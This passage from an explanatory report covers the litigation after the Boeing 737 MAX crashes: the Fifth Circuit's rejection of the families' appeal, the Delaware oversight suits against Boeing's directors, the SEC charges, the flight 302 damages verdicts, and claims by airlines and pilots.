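A week later, families who opposed the dismissal asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn it and to set aside both the 2021 and 2025 agreements. At the February 2026 hearing, Boeing's lawyer Paul Clement said that more than 60 families "affirmatively supported" the 2025 deal, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. The department argued that a trial could end in acquittal, which would have spared Boeing any further punishment.

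A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled against the families on 31 March 2026. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, because Boeing's breach had released the department from its obligations and left nothing to set aside. The 2025 agreement reused the earlier penalty calculations, but the families could have challenged those calculations as part of the new agreement.

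The panel found that the department had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement in a video call two weeks before signing. Prosecutors had explained that they were considering a non-prosecution agreement and that it would require them to drop the charge. The panel also rejected the argument about the statute of limitations. The conspiracy charge was still pending when Boeing signed, so prosecutors could bring it again if Boeing broke the new agreement.

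The panel did not decide whether O'Connor had been right to dismiss the case. The victims' rights law lets families appeal when a court denies them a right listed in the law, such as consultation, but it does not give them a general right to appeal the end of a prosecution.

Cassell objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Fifth Circuit had told the families in 2023 that they were too early and was now telling them that they were too late. He had a strong case on the 2021 agreement, because O'Connor had found that prosecutors broke the law in negotiating it and the families never obtained a remedy for that. The 2023 ruling did oblige the department to consult the families and O'Connor to hear them before the case ended, but it did not give them or him the power to insist on a trial.

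In April the families asked all the judges of the Fifth Circuit to review the decision, arguing that it let corporate defendants exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported on 26 May that the court had declined. That was the last reported step in the case as of late 2026. The dismissal stands, and prosecutors can revive the charge only if they find that Boeing has broken the 2025 agreement.

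## Civil lawsuits by shareholders, families, airlines and pilots

The criminal case depended on whether two Boeing pilots had deceived one group of FAA officials. The civil suits involved different legal questions, so different documents mattered. Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors relied on board papers because they had to show what the directors had neglected. Regulators and investors looked at Boeing's public statements. Families of those killed on flight 302 no longer had to prove fault after Boeing accepted liability in November 2021. Airlines and pilots who accuse Boeing of misleading them have to show what it told its customers.

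### What Delaware law asks of directors

In 2019, shareholders sued the directors of Boeing, a Delaware corporation, in the state's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company law. The suit was "derivative", meaning that the shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company. Directors normally decide whether a company sues anyone, so shareholders who want to sue on its behalf must first ask the board or show in detail why the directors could not consider the request impartially. One accepted reason is that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of being held liable. Many derivative suits therefore fail before anyone testifies.

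The duty of oversight is usually called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 Delaware decision. Directors can breach it by setting up no system for reporting problems to the board, or by having one and deliberately ignoring the problems reported through it. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith. *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) explains that the directors must have known they were not doing their job, and that even gross negligence is not enough.

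That standard protects directors who make a sincere effort but do it badly. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose products were linked to a listeria outbreak that killed three people. It held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central safety risk, which for an aircraft manufacturer is a crash.

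The engineers' messages about MCAS were of limited use under this law. One engineer asked about the single sensor in a December 2015 email, but the directors never saw it, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. The shareholders' better argument was that such a concern had no route to the board.

### The ruling of September 2021

The lead plaintiffs were New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, on behalf of the state pension fund, and a Colorado pension fund for police officers and firefighters. Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's records before they sue. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) presents the case as an example of how shareholders can use that right to get the detailed facts they need for an oversight claim. The funds reviewed more than 44,000 internal documents, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board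 agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*.

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on 7 September 2021 that the shareholders' claim against Boeing's directors could proceed, but dismissed the claim against its officers. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure by the directors.

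She found that in the years before the Lion Air crash, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee, which dealt with risk, concentrated on financial matters. The board did not discuss safety regularly. No rule required managers to report on it, and they mostly passed on favorable information or information about business strategy. Boeing had no established way of passing employees' safety complaints to the directors.

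The second finding was that the directors had ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash itself. Muilenburg first emailed them about the crash roughly a week after it happened. He later wrote again to dispute press reports that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS. The board held its first call on the subject on 23 November 2018, more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month Pierson wrote to every director about the Renton factory, the board considered an internal investigation but postponed it. After the second crash, one director suggested devoting a board meeting to quality and safety.

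Boeing's directors did not regularly receive decisions from the company's internal Safety Review Board, and this mattered most in November 2018. On November 15, the review board classified false angle-of-attack data as a safety issue. With regular reports, the directors could have asked how Boeing knew that crews would cope until the new software was ready, but they depended on what chief executive Dennis Muilenburg decided to tell them.

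A reporting line would probably have made less difference before the crash. Even the MAX program's two managers said they did not know about the ten-second simulator result, so a board committee would have had to ask unusually detailed questions to find out.

Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that favorable evidence missing from Boeing's records did not exist. The inference is fair, because Boeing had every reason to hand over any document showing that its directors had discussed safety. But it is not conclusive, since minutes are often brief and directors also talk informally.

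The directors disputed the account in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, objecting that the court had seen only a "partial record" and expressing confidence in what the full one would show. According to Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit*, the shareholders accused David Calhoun, by then chief executive, of exaggerating the board's safety oversight to journalists, while Boeing said they had misrepresented his remarks.

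The judge ruled only on whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. No court went on to decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The dates of calls and meetings are still fairly solid because they come from Boeing's own papers.

### The settlement

The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid Boeing the full amount, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). Bloomberg Law put the cost of the crashes to the company at more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1 percent of it.

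The shareholders also obtained changes to the board. At least three directors must have experience or expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive can no longer chair the board. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer must report to a board committee on aerospace safety. The company must also publicly disclose its programs for improving safety, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders.

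Boeing said the agreement built on steps it had already taken, so the shareholders cannot claim all the credit for the changes. But a settlement is harder to abandon than a voluntary policy. Zurn approved the settlement at a hearing on 23 February 2022 (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022) and entered final judgment a month later.

### A second case against the board

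The new reporting system became an issue in court after a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet on 5 January 2024. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Workers at Renton had opened the plug to repair rivets and had not put back the four bolts that secured it. They had not recorded removing the bolts, and nobody had inspected the work. Pierson had worried about unrecorded mistakes at the same factory.

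Pension funds from Oklahoma and Ohio accused the directors of another oversight failure. Zurn, who again heard the case, dismissed it on 13 August 2026. The board's papers now looked very different:

| | Board in 2018 | Board in 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at board meetings | Not a regular subject | Discussed at every meeting |
| Responsible committee | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
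| Reports from managers | No fixed requirement | Regular reports on risks, incidents and employees' concerns |
| First meeting after the accident | Optional call after more than three weeks | Committee meeting within a day |

The funds used this reporting as evidence against the directors, citing 95 pages' worth of presentations and updates and arguing that the board had seen dozens of red flags. Zurn replied that this approach would treat good practice as evidence of disloyalty. A red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and must relate closely to the harm that follows. She considered most of the reports "yellow flags", such as warnings about inexperienced staff and supplier defects, which often came with management's plans for dealing with them.

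One of those warnings concerned "stamping", the marking of manufacturing steps as complete. Boeing told directors in its 2023 compliance report that incorrect stamping had held steady since 2021, and that efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn took this as evidence that managers were working on the risk. A director could instead have concluded that two years of corrective plans had not worked, but failing to pursue this falls well short of bad faith.

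The reports also sometimes left out important details that directors needed. In 2022 and 2023 they mentioned that the FAA had opened investigations and taken formal action against Boeing. The funds believed that some of these cases concerned missing records of removed parts, the same failure that preceded the door plug accident. But the funds could not show that anyone had told the directors what the cases were about.

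In August 2022, managers gave the board's safety committee the results of a survey of the unit that certifies aircraft for the FAA. The results of Boeing's 2016 survey had reached the head of the MAX program but not the board, which then had no committee whose job was to ask for them.

Together, the two rulings show how limited the duty of oversight is. Directors can be held liable if they make no effort to hear about safety, so boards have a strong reason to demand reports. They have much less legal reason to act on those reports, and a thorough record of them helps protect directors if an accident happens anyway.

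### What Boeing told investors

On 22 September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, charged Boeing and Muilenburg with misleading investors. According to the SEC (2022), both knew after the first crash that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue but still assured the public that the aircraft was safe.

Part of the case concerned a press release that Boeing issued a month after the Lion Air crash and that Muilenburg had edited and approved. According to the summary of the SEC's order in *SEC Brings Action Against Boeing & Former CEO* (2022), the release selected facts from an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. Some of those facts were relevant, since mechanics had fitted a badly calibrated sensor. But the Safety Review Board had reached its decision about two weeks earlier, and Boeing did not disclose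 in the release that it considered its own aircraft part of the problem.

In the other statements, made in April 2019 after the second crash, Muilenburg denied that anything had slipped through certification. The SEC found that he already had information casting doubt on parts of that process. He also knew by then that Forkner's messages existed, though he said he did not know what was in them.

Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million. Neither admitted or denied the findings, and Boeing described the settlement as part of a broader effort to resolve legal matters responsibly, ABC7 Chicago reported. The SEC's order accused Boeing of failing to use "reasonable care", according to NYU Law's *Defendant Name*, an entry in a database of SEC cases. This finding of negligence does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive investors, which helps explain why the SEC could act on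 statements that prosecutors had left out of the criminal charge.

Investors brought a class action against Boeing in federal court in Illinois soon after the Ethiopian crash. They alleged that the company had put profit and growth ahead of safety and honesty, according to *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement* (2022) by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders. They had not reached a settlement when ISS described the case in March 2022.

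Private investors have a harder case to prove than the SEC. Under the main federal law against securities fraud, they must show that Boeing knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The SEC's orders identify statements that could support such a claim, but do not prove that Boeing knew they were misleading or was reckless in making them. A separate investors' suit in Virginia, still pending in August 2026, concerns what Boeing said about safety and quality before the door plug accident.

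### Boeing accepts liability for flight 302

Relatives of people killed on flight 302 sued Boeing in federal court in Chicago, where the company was then based. In November 2021, Boeing and the families' lawyers filed an agreement in which Boeing accepted that it had built an aircraft with an unsafe condition that caused the crash, and took sole responsibility for compensating the families. Boeing gave up the right to blame the pilots, the airline or the maker of the sensor. The families gave up punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than make up for a loss.

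The families probably lost less than it seems by giving up punitive damages. Illinois did not generally allow them in wrongful-death cases at the time, although lawyers could have argued that another state's law applied. In return, the families no longer had to prove that the design was defective or answer claims that the crew should have saved the aircraft. They also avoided the later dispute over whether a bird or a production defect had disabled the sensor.

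The agreement also removed most of the reason to question Boeing's engineers and executives under oath, because once Boeing accepted liability, their answers no longer affected whether it had to pay. In an ordinary product liability case, the families' lawyers would have asked who answered the December 2015 email, why those at the June 2016 meeting saw no need for a redesign, and who should have told Forkner about the new version of MCAS.

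Nearly all the suits over both crashes ended in confidential settlements. The last of the Lion Air cases settled in late February 2026, according to *Crash d’un 737 MAX* (2026), the Swiss broadcaster La Télé's account of the third trial over flight 302.

### Three verdicts

By August 2026, juries had decided damages in three cases, all in Chicago:

| Verdict | Person killed | Award |
|---|---|---|
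| November 2025 | Shikha Garg, a consultant to the United Nations | $28.45 million |
| May 2026 | Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American | $49.5 million |
| August 2026 | Mick Ryan, a 39-year-old Irish engineer with the World Food Programme | $29 million |

Jurors in such a trial decide how much to award for the family's losses and the victim's suffering. In 2023, Judge Jorge Alonso had rejected Boeing's attempt to keep juries from considering passengers' fear and suffering before the impact. Evidence about how the aircraft behaved during the six-minute flight could therefore still affect the award, though evidence about who had approved the design in 2016 was much less relevant.

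Boeing did not dispute that it owed substantial sums. At the May trial, its lawyer, Dan Webb, told the court that he and the Stumo family's lawyer disagreed only about the exact amount, according to La Télé.

The Ryan trial opened on 3 August. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* had called it Boeing's "most evidence-packed trial yet". Law360's *UN Worker Died In 'Needless' Boeing Crash, Ill. Jury Hears* reported that jurors heard the crash was preventable and "needless". The family's lawyers could make that point without asking the jury to decide who was at fault.

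The Stumo award was about 70 percent larger than either of the others. Liability was agreed and punitive damages were excluded, so the awards were supposed to reflect each family's loss, and juries can differ widely on that even when the facts are similar. The larger award therefore does not show that the jury took a harsher view of Boeing's conduct. After the Ryan verdict, two suits over flight 302 remained open.

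### A public hearing or a payment

*Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker* (Corry, 2026) reports that Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, turned down settlement offers because she wanted accountability. She had also led the families who asked the federal court to consider a fuller account of Boeing's crime. At the trial, she heard the company admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026).

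The argument for a public hearing is that families can be compensated without learning what happened. Confidential settlements produce no public findings, and Boeing's criminal case ended without a trial. Families who wanted Boeing's engineers and managers cross-examined had few other options. The House interviews with the MAX program's two managers had left many questions unanswered.

Boeing's case for paying without a full trial is also substantial. Families received compensation without years of argument over fault or having to hear the company blame two dead pilots. Most chose to settle. A trial would have carried some risk for them too, because a jury might have put part of the blame on the airline or the crew.

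The agreement also benefited Boeing by removing the threat of punitive damages and avoiding repeated trials in which lawyers would have shown juries the ten-second result and the engineers' emails. Boeing's benefit does not make the agreement unfair to the families, who had lawyers and gained a good deal from it.

In accepting "full responsibility", Boeing admitted only that the aircraft was unsafe and that this caused the crash. It did not say which employees had known about the danger, what they had told their managers or why the warnings had not led to a design change. A family could get a public acknowledgment of fault from a damages trial, but could not learn these details there.

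### Airlines and pilots

Airlines and pilots who sued Boeing for misrepresentation generally had to show that it said something false, that they relied on it in making their own decisions and that this caused them a loss. How much they had to prove Boeing knew depended on whether they claimed fraud or negligence.

The union for Southwest Airlines' pilots sued Boeing in a Texas state court in October 2019, alleging that the company had misled pilots into agreeing to fly the MAX as part of their 2016 contract with the airline. The union sought more than $100 million for pay the pilots lost when Southwest canceled flights because of the grounding. Boeing argued that federal labor law barred the claims because they depended on that contract. In June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court disagreed and allowed the case to continue.

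The union sued shortly before Forkner's chat about the simulator became public, so the messages did not prompt the suit. Boeing later admitted that two technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, which has made part of the union's claim easier to argue.

Reliance is a harder issue. Boeing can argue that it did not hide MCAS from Southwest, because it gave the airline two slides on the system in 2014. That argument is weaker against the pilots, who never received the slides, and the slides predate the redesign of MCAS. The union also has to show that its members would have refused to fly the MAX or demanded different terms if they had known more.

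Norwegian Air announced a compensation claim against Boeing in June 2020, when it canceled its remaining MAX orders. LOT Polish Airlines sued in federal court in Seattle in 2021, alleging that Boeing had misrepresented the aircraft. Airlines making such claims can cite Boeing's early promise that pilots of the older 737 would need no simulator course, and Forkner's emails discouraging simulator sessions.

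Such statements are useful because Boeing made them directly to the people deciding whether to buy the aircraft and how to train for it, while the engineers' emails about sensors and repeated activation went only to colleagues. The emails could help show that Boeing had reason to doubt its own assurances, but an airline would still have to show that the people giving those assurances knew of the doubts or should have checked.

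The jury that acquitted Forkner in 2022 had heard a similar theory, that airlines paid for the MAX without important information about it. His acquittal does not defeat the civil claims, because prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he intended to cheat Boeing's customers. A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not, and can also rely on the conduct of other employees. Some states require clear and convincing evidence for fraud, a higher standard but still lower than the criminal one.
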